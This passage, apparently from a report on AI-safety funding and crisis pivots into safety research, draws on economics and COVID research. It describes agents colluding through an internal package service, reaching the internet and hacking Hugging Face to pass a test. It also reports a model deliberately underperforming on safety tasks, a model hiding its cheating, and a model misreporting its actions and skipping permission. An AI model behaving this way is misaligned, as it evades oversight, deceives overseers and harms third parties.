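The figure of 74 is an estimate based on other models. If models that capable score anywhere from 71 to 77, method B's effect could be anywhere from −2 to 4. Method A's effect doesn't depend on this estimate, because method A didn't change capability. This is a good reason to prefer experiments that keep capability constant, even for someone who isn't worried about capabilities research.

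Other things matter besides the differential effect. A company choosing a model to answer its customers would reasonably prefer method B, since a score of 75 is better than 70 whatever caused it. Subtracting the expected score also doesn't account for any new danger that the extra capability brings. Suppose method C makes the model exactly as capable as method B does but raises its safety score to 90. Its differential effect is 16, compared with 10 for method A. If the extra capability does as much harm as losing *h* points of safety, method C is better overall than method A only if 16 − *h* is greater than 10, which means *h* is less than 6. Nobody knows how large *h* is for real methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that especially cautious researchers avoid gains in general capabilities, but this would rule out method C even if *h* were 1.

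A method can also have a positive differential effect while making a model less safe. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by using two measures. Effective robustness is the safety margin *D* of the treated model, with *S* as its score on harder images and *C* as its accuracy on standard ones. Relative robustness is the change in the score itself:

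$$\text{relative robustness} = S_{\text{treated}} - S_{\text{untreated}}$$

Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method should improve both accuracy on a harder test and effective robustness, which is how far that accuracy exceeds what a classifier's ordinary accuracy predicts. They tested 204 image classifiers, some of them on sets of nearly identical video frames, where a classifier got credit only if it was right about the hardest frame in the set. On one such test, classifiers with adversarial training scored an average of 6.7 percentage points higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the training had lowered ordinary accuracy so much that, for one common type of classifier, the adversarially trained versions scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the test than versions without that training. A developer who reported only effective robustness would have presented this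 loss as an improvement.

These comparisons can catch many misleading claims. Taori and colleagues found that researchers typically cited higher scores on difficult images as evidence of robustness, although better accuracy on ordinary images could often explain the gains. But the comparisons don't suit all safety research. Work on what could go wrong may have no score to report, and if a method must be used in a large model's initial training, training a second model without it may cost too much.

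Researchers can also game the comparison by giving the untreated model less training than the treated one, or by measuring capability with a test that the method doesn't affect. Even a test chosen honestly can miss important changes. For example, RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores but made it much more useful. Reviewers could prevent some of these problems by choosing the capability tests themselves.

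Funders must usually decide what to support before anyone has run the experiment. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropic partners, including Open Philanthropy, issued a $20 million call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It therefore excluded work that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, explain why it was critical to their system and describe how they would test it. NSF would return proposals without review if they lacked these sections. Projects with budgets above $800,000 also had to include experiments on an actual system.

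This rule would probably have excluded the mathematics group, unless its safety plan was very persuasive. But the call also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. Jailbreak resistance is one of the safety properties that didn't improve with capability in the 2024 study, so a funder looking for differential progress might have wanted such proposals.

It is unclear whether the rule changed anyone's behavior. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement for AI safety researchers, quoted it, so some potential applicants knew about it. The $10.9 million in grants NSF later announced included a Princeton project to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when necessary. Another project would test how AI in power systems copes with rare events. These sound like genuine safety projects, but NSF might have chosen them without the rule. Measuring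 the rule's effect would require knowing which proposals NSF turned away because of it, and which ones applicants changed or never sent because of it.

### Whether a company would do the work anyway

A funder can also ask whether a project would happen without the grant. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to favor neglected problems and list reasons why people might neglect one. For instance, the benefits may go to people who aren't paying customers, or the work may guard against disasters that are very rare or far in the future. A company has little commercial reason to work on such problems, but it has an obvious reason to make its models better at mathematics, so the relabeled mathematics project would fail this test.

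The test also bears on a common defense of capabilities research, which is that researchers need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many others are already working on general capabilities, so safety researchers can work on existing problems and use the more capable models once they are built. They are similarly skeptical of teams that say they must race ahead because their motives are the purest. They doubt that such a team could count on keeping a large lead, and even if it could, they think extra money for safety research might reduce risk more.

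However, a project that fails this test isn't necessarily relabeled capabilities work. A travel agency that pays for a safer chatbot is supporting real safety work, even though the agency profits from it. The test is more useful for deciding where a donor's money is needed than for deciding what counts as safety.

It also requires a forecast, which can be badly wrong. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled early doubts about RLHF. Based on those doubts, a funder would probably have concluded that companies would ignore the method, but OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

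A yes-or-no answer to whether companies would do the work anyway can mislead a funder, even when the forecast is reasonable. Suppose one project would reduce risk by 100 units and has an 80% chance of being done by companies soon, while another would reduce risk by 15 units and has no chance of being done by them. If both cost the same and would succeed, funding the first adds 20 units on average (20% of 100) and funding the second adds 15. The funder should choose the first, even though companies will probably do it anyway. Funding it would be worth still more if that made the work happen years earlier.

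Companies could exploit the test by saying they can't afford safety work they had planned to do. If a foundation then paid for it, they could spend their own money on capabilities. Academic researchers could pass by choosing problems that everyone ignores because solving them wouldn't help. Funders would therefore also need to ask how much a project would reduce risk if it worked, and applicants have an incentive to exaggerate that. Nobody appears to have measured whether asking about commercial motives changes which safety projects get funded.

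## What happened when money and urgency reached other research fields

Nobody has good figures on how much AI safety funding goes to relabeled work, but better records exist for other fields. Economists have used Chinese tax returns to separate relabeled research spending from real spending, and American grant applications to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

### A tax cut that rewarded reported research

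Chinese businesses' spending on research and development (R&D) rose from 0.5% of GDP in 1996 to more than 1.5% in 2011. Part of the reason was a program called InnoCom, which cuts a company's income tax if it reports spending enough of its revenue on R&D. After a 2008 reform, qualifying companies paid 15% instead of the standard 25%. A company that fell just short got no reduction, so reporting slightly more R&D could save it a lot of money.

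*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. The table shows how much R&D companies of different sizes needed to report, and what happened around each threshold.

| Annual sales | R&D needed, as a share of sales | Average rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
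|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan (about $8 million) | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

Companies' reported R&D clustered just above the threshold for their own size, not above the thresholds for other sizes. The best evidence that the tax cut caused this comes from large foreign-owned companies. Before 2008 they already paid low tax rates, and their reported R&D showed no clear clustering. After the reform ended those low rates, their reported R&D began to cluster at 3%.

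The last column shows the evidence of relabeling. Chinese accounting rules group R&D with administrative expenses such as office salaries and business travel. Hiring more engineers needn't change a company's other administrative expenses, but recording part of its travel budget as R&D lowers them by the amount moved. Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in these other expenses at all three thresholds. For large companies, the drop equaled about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

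The drop did not appear at thresholds meant for companies of a different size, and there was no sign that companies were misreporting their sales. Some of the drop could still be innocent, because a company might have noticed R&D it had previously recorded as something else, or cut its office costs to pay for research. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was innocent, their main estimates hardly changed.

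The drop can't give the relabeled share by itself, because the companies that took part differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax cut against the cost of real research and the risk that the authorities will catch it relabeling. They defined the relabeled share as

$$\delta = \frac{\text{reported R\&D} - \text{real R\&D}}{\text{reported R\&D}}$$

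and estimated that it averaged 24.2% among large companies that used the program. It ranged from 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile to 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. Companies that found it hardest to expand their real research relabeled the most.

The 24.2% is a share of all the R&D these companies reported, including research they would have done anyway. Relabeling made up a much larger share of the increase. The median company in the program raised its real R&D by 16.4%. If a company raises its real spending from 100 to 116.4, and relabeling makes up 24.2% of what it reports, it reports about 153.6. Only 16.4 of the reported increase of 53.6 is real, and the other 37.2, or 69%, is relabeling. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it shows how a surge can produce some real growth in research and reported growth about three times as large.

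In the earlier grant example, a large enough reward made real redirection a better choice than relabeling. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a larger tax cut led to more real research but also raised the relabeled share, partly because it attracted companies with poorer research opportunities. With the threshold at 6%, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points.

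Auditing made a large difference in the simulations. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with an American-style tax credit, which any company can claim on additional R&D. InnoCom cost about 2.5 units of tax revenue for each unit of real research it added. The credit cost 0.15 if nobody relabeled, but 4.13 if companies relabeled 24% of their R&D. The two policies cost the same at about 14% relabeling. More relabeling is likely under a credit because inspectors have to check every company that claims it, whereas InnoCom has fewer applicants and they go through a special audit.

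Even with this much relabeling, the program may have been worthwhile. Chen and colleagues estimated that it would slightly reduce welfare if research helped only the company that paid for it, but would break even if doubling R&D across the economy raised every company's productivity by 6.9% through the spread of knowledge. Earlier studies of other countries estimated that effect at around 20%.

### How the nanotechnology label spread

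Tax records can show relabeling because each expense has to be entered in one category or another. Relabeling is harder to detect in a scientific field, which has no such categories and where a valuable label can change what people count as part of the field.

Nanotechnology became popular in the 1980s through ambitious proposals for building things atom by atom, and the US government began a large national funding program in 2000. In *Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018), the management scholar Stine Grodal followed the groups involved. Futurists and government officials, who identified strongly with the field, at first favored a broad definition because it brought in more people and resources. Scientists and entrepreneurs who identified less strongly with it adopted the label to get those resources. The futurists and officials later narrowed the definition and tried to keep some of the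 newcomers out.

Grodal's study is a history, so it doesn't estimate how much nanotechnology research was old work under a new name. Many chemists had always worked with structures a few nanometers across, so the label was accurate for them. The case suggests that a field's established members may help loosen its definition while money is coming in, even if they regret it afterward.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

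The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for research on particular topics, such as brain tumors in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate what scientists want in return for changing topics.

Myers compared each scientist's earlier papers with the text of each call. The similarity of two documents *a* and *b* was

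$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\, w_{j,b}$$

where *w<sub>j,a</sub>* measures how important topic *j* is in document *a*. The weight is higher when a document uses the topic often and when few other documents do. Two papers that both discuss a rare virus therefore score as more similar than two that both discuss cells.

Myers then looked at who applied. If scientists apply to a funding call far from their work only when it offers much more money than a call close to their work, the extra money shows roughly how much they want to avoid changing topic. Scientists may also stay away because they expect many competitors, so Myers estimated how many rivals each could expect and adjusted for it.

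A scientist's similarity to a call mattered much more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* covers about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls. In that data, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

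An early version of the study estimated that moving a scientist one standard deviation away from earlier work takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). This is the grant money a scientist would have to expect, not the cost of the move itself.

One standard deviation is a small distance. The appendix describes a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one would test a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. It takes the fourfold increase to get the scientist to choose the second project over the first, even though both test vaccines against viruses in monkeys.

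*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that changing a scientist's research by 30% takes about $4 million in expected funding, which is more than NIH awards under any of its common grant types. The targeted calls set aside about $2 million to $3 million each, and in their first year the awards were 9% to 22% larger than ordinary ones. Calls of this size therefore mostly attract people who already work on related topics.

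Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. To measure the grants' effects, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

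Scientists therefore did change subjects, but only temporarily. A funder who counted papers two years after a call would think it had moved people into a new field, but might find six years later that most had gone back to their old subjects. Myers noted that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratories. Funders nearly always expect papers from a grant, so a scientist who needs a year to learn a new subject has little to show for it.

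These prices come from ordinary grant competitions, in which scientists can usually apply for money to continue their existing work. Scientists who have lost their old funding, or who think a new problem is urgent, would probably switch topics for less money.

### The pivot penalty

Scientists who do move may produce less valuable work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had.

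They measured distance by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited before. If **r**<sub>new</sub> lists how often each journal appears in the new paper's references, and **r**<sub>past</sub> does the same for the author's earlier papers, the size of the move is

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{past}}}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{r}_{\text{past}} \rVert}$$

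The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before and 1 if none of the journals overlap. For example, an author who used to divide references equally between two journals and now cites only one scores about 0.29. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology categories instead of journals.

This measure separates redirection from relabeling well. A mathematics group that rewrote its introduction to mention AI safety but kept its old references would score close to 0, whatever the paper's title. Adding a few safety references for show would raise the score only slightly.

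Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year, and they used a similar standard for patents. If distance made no difference, about 5% of works at every distance would qualify.

| | High-impact share after the smallest moves | High-impact share after the largest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Patents | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The penalty appeared in nearly every area of science and technology, among both junior and senior researchers, and has grown over the past five decades. After large moves, preprints were also less likely to be published in journals, and patents had lower market value. These results make it harder to blame the penalty entirely on citation habits.

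Hill and colleagues also found the penalty after events that researchers hadn't planned. When a journal retracts an important paper, for instance, scientists who were building on it may have to find something else to study. The penalty therefore isn't explained only by researchers changing topic because their work was already going badly.

*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version, praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the result. It also said the study had paid too little attention to the benefits of changing topic. It questioned the use of journals instead of fields because two journals can cover the same subject, so a researcher who starts reading a different one may appear to have moved further than they have.

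Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Researchers tend to cite people they know, and newcomers know few people in the field. A paper that saves others from wasting a year on a bad idea may get few citations, because they never write the papers that would have cited it. Wrong papers can get many citations. A March 2020 study promoting hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment, which its journal retracted in 2024, has thousands.

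Even if citations measured usefulness perfectly, moving to a more important problem could be worth the penalty. Papers written after the largest moves were about 30% as likely to have a high impact as those written after the smallest (2.2% versus 7.4%). If the value of the work fell in the same proportion, a move would be worthwhile when the new problem was more than about 3.4 times as important as the old one. A large group of newcomers could then lower the average quality of a field's research while adding to its total value.

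### Rapid redirection during COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers an unusually strong reason to accept the penalty for changing topics. Hill and colleagues found that papers on COVID-19 had a high impact overall, but the impact was lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. Interest in the subject increased citations for almost any paper about it, without making experience less important.

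Some of the most useful pandemic research came from people who changed the problem they worked on but kept their methods. BioNTech, a German company, had worked mainly on cancer treatments that use messenger RNA to tell cells which proteins to make. It began designing a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, soon after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and developed it with Pfizer. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas et al., 2020) reported eight cases of COVID-19 among people who received the vaccine and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. The vaccine therefore prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). Britain authorized it in December, less than 11 months after the sequence was published.

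This speed depended on work done before there was any urgency. Researchers had studied related viruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and found a way to hold the spike protein, the part of the virus that the vaccine imitates, in a useful shape. BioNTech and Pfizer had also been working together on an influenza vaccine since 2018.

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients hospitalized with Covid-19, enrolled its first patient nine days after its leaders drafted the plan. One of them, Martin Landray, had spent much of his career running very large trials of heart disease treatments. The trial assigned patients to treatments at random and recorded whether they were alive 28 days later. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2021) reports its results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid.

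| Patients at the start of treatment | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Receiving oxygen without a ventilator | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Receiving neither | 14.0% | 17.8% |

Doctors could start using the drug for the sickest patients at once, because hospitals already had it. They also learned not to give it to patients who didn't need oxygen, since the trial found no benefit for them and possibly some harm. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths.

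Most of the new trials were much less useful. In *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), Bugin and Woodcock found that only about 5% of the treatment groups they reviewed worldwide were in randomized trials large enough to give a reliable answer. Few of the other trials were relabeled work, since their organizers were treating patients with a new disease. But many hospitals had started small trials of their own, which competed for patients and often couldn't show whether a drug worked.

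The share of useful trials was therefore very low, but useful knowledge still grew faster than it would have without the rush. The weak trials may have done harm, because a patient who joined a small trial with no proper comparison group couldn't also help RECOVERY reach a result sooner. British health officials reduced this problem by encouraging hospitals to put patients into a few national trials.

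### Which of these conditions AI safety shares

Everyone running a COVID-19 trial agreed that fewer deaths would be better, so newcomers could contribute without first deciding what the field was for. AI safety has no agreed boundary, so two newcomers could each think the other was working on something other than safety. Some parts of the field have clear goals. A researcher who tries to stop a model from helping people build biological weapons knows what success would look like, but someone studying whether an AI system has the right values may have to spend years working out what to measure.

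Feedback in AI research can be faster than in medicine. Researchers can test a model against thousands of jailbreaks in hours, while each patient's result in RECOVERY took 28 days. But these quick results concern models that already exist. Someone trying to prevent a future system from deceiving its developers can't yet observe that failure, and has to rely on experiments with weaker models that may not behave the same way. A newcomer to this work could follow a bad idea for a long time without finding out that it's bad.

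Medicine also had an agreed test before the pandemic began, the randomized trial. It works in much the same way for an expert and a newcomer, and it can prove a sincere researcher wrong. RECOVERY counted deaths, and nobody disputed that this was a relevant measure. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is to compare the same model with and without a safety method. This can show that the method changed the score, but people may still disagree about whether the score measures safety.

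AI safety funders also have weaker records to check than the Chinese tax authorities, who could compare a company's expenses with its business partners' invoices. An invoice for computing time shows that a group ran an experiment, but not whether the experiment was about safety. Funders could more easily copy InnoCom's approach to auditing by making fewer awards and examining each one closely, although this would favor large organizations and might shut out small groups with good ideas.

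Changing topic may cost less in AI than in biomedicine, where one piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. The same computers and software can run many different AI experiments, which would help if AI researchers moved into safety in a crisis. But Myers's prices also reflect how much scientists know about their own subjects and how much they like them, and AI researchers who moved would lose some of that expertise and enjoyment too.

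## Whether a crisis pivot would add to safety work or dilute it

NIH has to offer larger grants to draw scientists into new subjects, but an AI company can reassign its employees. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into another company's computers. This was a partial example of a crisis pivot, a rapid move of researchers from other work into safety after an alarming event or during a short critical period.

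OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone left one another messages in an internal service for software packages and used the same service to reach the internet. In July, while looking for a way to pass the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

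### The case for a late rush into safety

The optimistic argument for a crisis pivot assumes that many capable AI researchers work on other subjects, that their skills would transfer to safety, that alarm would get them to switch, and that enough time would remain for their work to matter. If these assumptions are true, a field that is small today could become large once the danger is obvious.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to expect late work to be useful. People who are close to a danger can see it more clearly, so they waste less effort on problems that never arise. OpenAI's engineers now know that agents can turn a package service into a message board, which few people would have thought to study in 2020. But Ord also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one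 before, so adding many people near the end can't make up for years of missed work.

Many people could move into safety work. Glass.ai counts more than 10,600 employees at four leading AI companies who don't work on safety full time. Many of them sell products or manage offices, but if 5% switched, about 530 people would join the 373 already working on safety. AI models could also provide labor. But OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

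Whether skills transfer depends on the task. OpenAI's account of the incident includes some problems that ordinary engineers could work on at once. For example, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An engineer who has built training tasks for capabilities research could look for impossible tasks and reward a model for stopping safely. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward stopping safely.

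Other problems take much longer to learn. OpenAI believes that its agents began passing messages because it had trained models to work in teams, and the behavior spread to agents that weren't allowed to communicate. Nobody can yet reliably predict which behaviors will spread like this. Someone who moved to this problem from product engineering might need months to produce anything useful. They would probably face a larger pivot penalty than someone who moved to testing sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents run.

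David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies should rely on experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. These experts know how to design systems in which one broken machine or human error can't cause a disaster. Some of their methods would need changing because AI systems, unlike nuclear reactors, may find ways around their own safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* also reports Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only as they emerge. A crisis pivot has the same weakness if it begins only after something has gone wrong.

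The evidence that alarm would move people is mixed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story, reports that staff began warning OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, but if the employees are right, one actual break-in had more effect than years of warnings.

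Many OpenAI employees are worried. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. But signing a petition is much easier than changing jobs, so this is weak evidence that they would move into safety. That decision is also largely up to their managers. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

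Lack of time is the most serious problem for the optimistic argument. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking measures such as slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. When OpenAI decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor had been out for less than a month. The model studied in a six-month safety project could therefore be several generations old by the time the project finished.

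A pivot takes time, but it can also create some, because a capabilities researcher who moves into safety adds to safety work and stops advancing capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that its response to the incident significantly delayed its frontier research. Still, a delay at one company slows the field less than it slows that company, because competitors continue to advance.

### When experienced researchers run out of time

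Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. In AI safety, the few experienced researchers would have to mentor newcomers, review their proposals and check their results. This could reduce the amount of genuine safety work as well as its share of all work labeled safety.

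Suppose *N* newcomers join when *T* months remain. Each needs *L* months to learn the work and, while learning, takes up a share *s* of an experienced researcher's time. Afterward, each produces *q* times as much as an experienced researcher. If *T* is at least *L*, the change in the total amount of work, measured in months of an experienced researcher's output, is

$$\Delta W = N\,[\,q(T-L) - sL\,]$$

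The newcomers add to the total only if *T* is greater than *L*(1 + *s*/*q*). The table uses invented numbers: 100 newcomers, each of whom takes up 20% of an experienced researcher's time while learning and is then half as productive as an experienced researcher.

| Work the newcomers take up | Change after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that takes six months to learn | −60 | −120 | +180 |
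| A defined task that takes two weeks to learn | +115 | +265 | +565 |

The research would take 8.4 months to make up for the time spent on training, while the defined task would take about three weeks. If a crisis lasted only six months, 100 sincere and talented newcomers could leave the field with less research than it would have had without them. The model leaves out any safety benefit from ending the newcomers' old work and assumes they learn nothing from one another, so it may underestimate the benefit of their joining. It also assumes that mentoring doesn't get worse as groups grow, which is probably too optimistic.

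OpenAI's missed warning shows how information can fail to reach the people who could act on it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. But the leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 didn't know that the board existed or how important it was. They rebuilt the package service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had built a new one. If a hundred more people had been watching the agents, they might have produced more warnings, but the same leaders might have missed those too.

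In October, OpenAI then fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who were among the people best placed to supervise newcomers. Korbak had been the main technical contact for an outside investigation of the incident, Wang had helped lead work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and Balesni had worked on tests of alignment. Korbak and colleagues believe the firings have made others afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied punishing them for speaking out and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Even if the firings were justified, newcomers have three fewer experienced people at the company to learn from.

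### When newcomers stay close to their old work

Myers found that scientists prefer new topics that resemble their old ones, and AI researchers would probably do the same. A specialist in mathematical reasoning might study oversight using mathematics problems, and a security engineer might work on sandboxes. The sandbox work could be exactly what is needed, but the mathematics work could turn into capabilities research presented as safety work.

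If newcomers mostly choose problems of the second kind, the share of genuine safety work falls. The amount falls only if they also take resources that other safety researchers need, as in the earlier grant example when money ran short. At an AI company, the scarce resource is often computing power. OpenAI gave safety work some protection in August, when many of its research workloads couldn't resume until they met new security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave priority to moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments.

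Even if newcomers do no relabeled work, an important problem could stay neglected while both the amount and the share of genuine safety work rise. If 80 of 100 newcomers are security engineers, the field may get excellent sandboxes but very little research on why models try to escape from them.

### When managers count people with safety titles

During a crisis, journalists and governments ask companies what they are doing about safety, and it is convenient to answer with the number of people working on it. Managers can raise this number by changing job titles. This usually lowers the share of work labeled as safety that is genuine, but not the amount, because the retitled employees and the existing safety researchers all keep doing what they did before. The amount ends up lower than it would have been if a company changes titles to avoid hiring. For example, a company that had planned to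 recruit 100 safety researchers might instead give that title to 100 existing employees.

OpenAI's reorganizations show how little we can learn from a headcount. On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that the company was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second such merger in less than two years. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm about the Hugging Face incident until July 19, so the merger wasn't a response to it.

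The merger could improve safety work. OpenAI now says it applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, which is easier if safety researchers work closely with the people who run the training. But one executive is now responsible for both research progress and safety work that may delay it. Anyone who counted all of Glaese's staff as safety researchers would also find far more of them than before, even if nobody's work had changed.

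The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks, is also partly about labels. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web that it hadn't, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the two accounts agree on how OpenAI has divided the work. The objection in the original article was that no single team still had an overview of all the risks.

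Reports also differ on whether the team lost people. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to staff cuts, while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that a spokesperson had already described the work as distributed across several teams in April 2025. OpenAI had also moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in 2024, a small pivot out of safety. To judge whether the latest arrangement weakened preparedness, outsiders would need to know which risk assessments stopped and whether anyone still has the authority to block a release.

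### When standards shift toward what is easy to measure

Managers new to a field need some way to judge its work, so they may prefer work that produces numbers quickly. A security team can report how many flaws it found this week, but a researcher studying deception might have nothing to report for months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* gives an example from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In roughly a quarter of an hour, the company's ChatGPT Work product turned up 13 security problems on Brockman's personal website, and it then worked on fixing them for a further hour. A personal website, though, is much simpler than the computers OpenAI uses to train its models.

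At first, this shift lowers the share of work on the most important problems. It also lowers the total amount of that work if experienced researchers drop difficult questions because their managers no longer reward work on them. Training models to do well on an easy measure can also hide a problem. Baker and colleagues' model learned to hide its cheating, so a manager who counted only admissions of cheating would have recorded an improvement.

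Measurement can also keep standards from falling. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Without the tests, safety researchers would have had only their impressions to weigh against the commercial reasons for a release.

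The cancellation is better evidence of a real change than a new job title, because the company gave up a product. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked but safety researchers considered dangerous.

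### The computing power OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI had promised a large increase in resources for safety three years before the Hugging Face incident. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to try to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to that amount, and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote when he left OpenAI that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. These accounts come mostly from people who were unhappy with the company, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing that it kept the promise.

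The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of it. A company could also meet such a target by counting as alignment research the ordinary training that makes its products helpful.

In an interview covered by Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman called dividing computing power the hardest problem at OpenAI and said that research leaders decide which research gets it. The people who decide how much computing power goes to safety research may therefore also run the projects that compete with it. This could explain how a company might sincerely make a promise like the one in 2023 and then fail to keep it.

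Since the incident, OpenAI has tied some safety spending to the use of its models. It requires monitoring whenever models above a certain capability level use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. The figure is similar to the one in the 2023 pledge, but this computing power goes to monitoring rather than alignment research. The spending is also harder to cut quietly, because monitoring is a condition of running the models.

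### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

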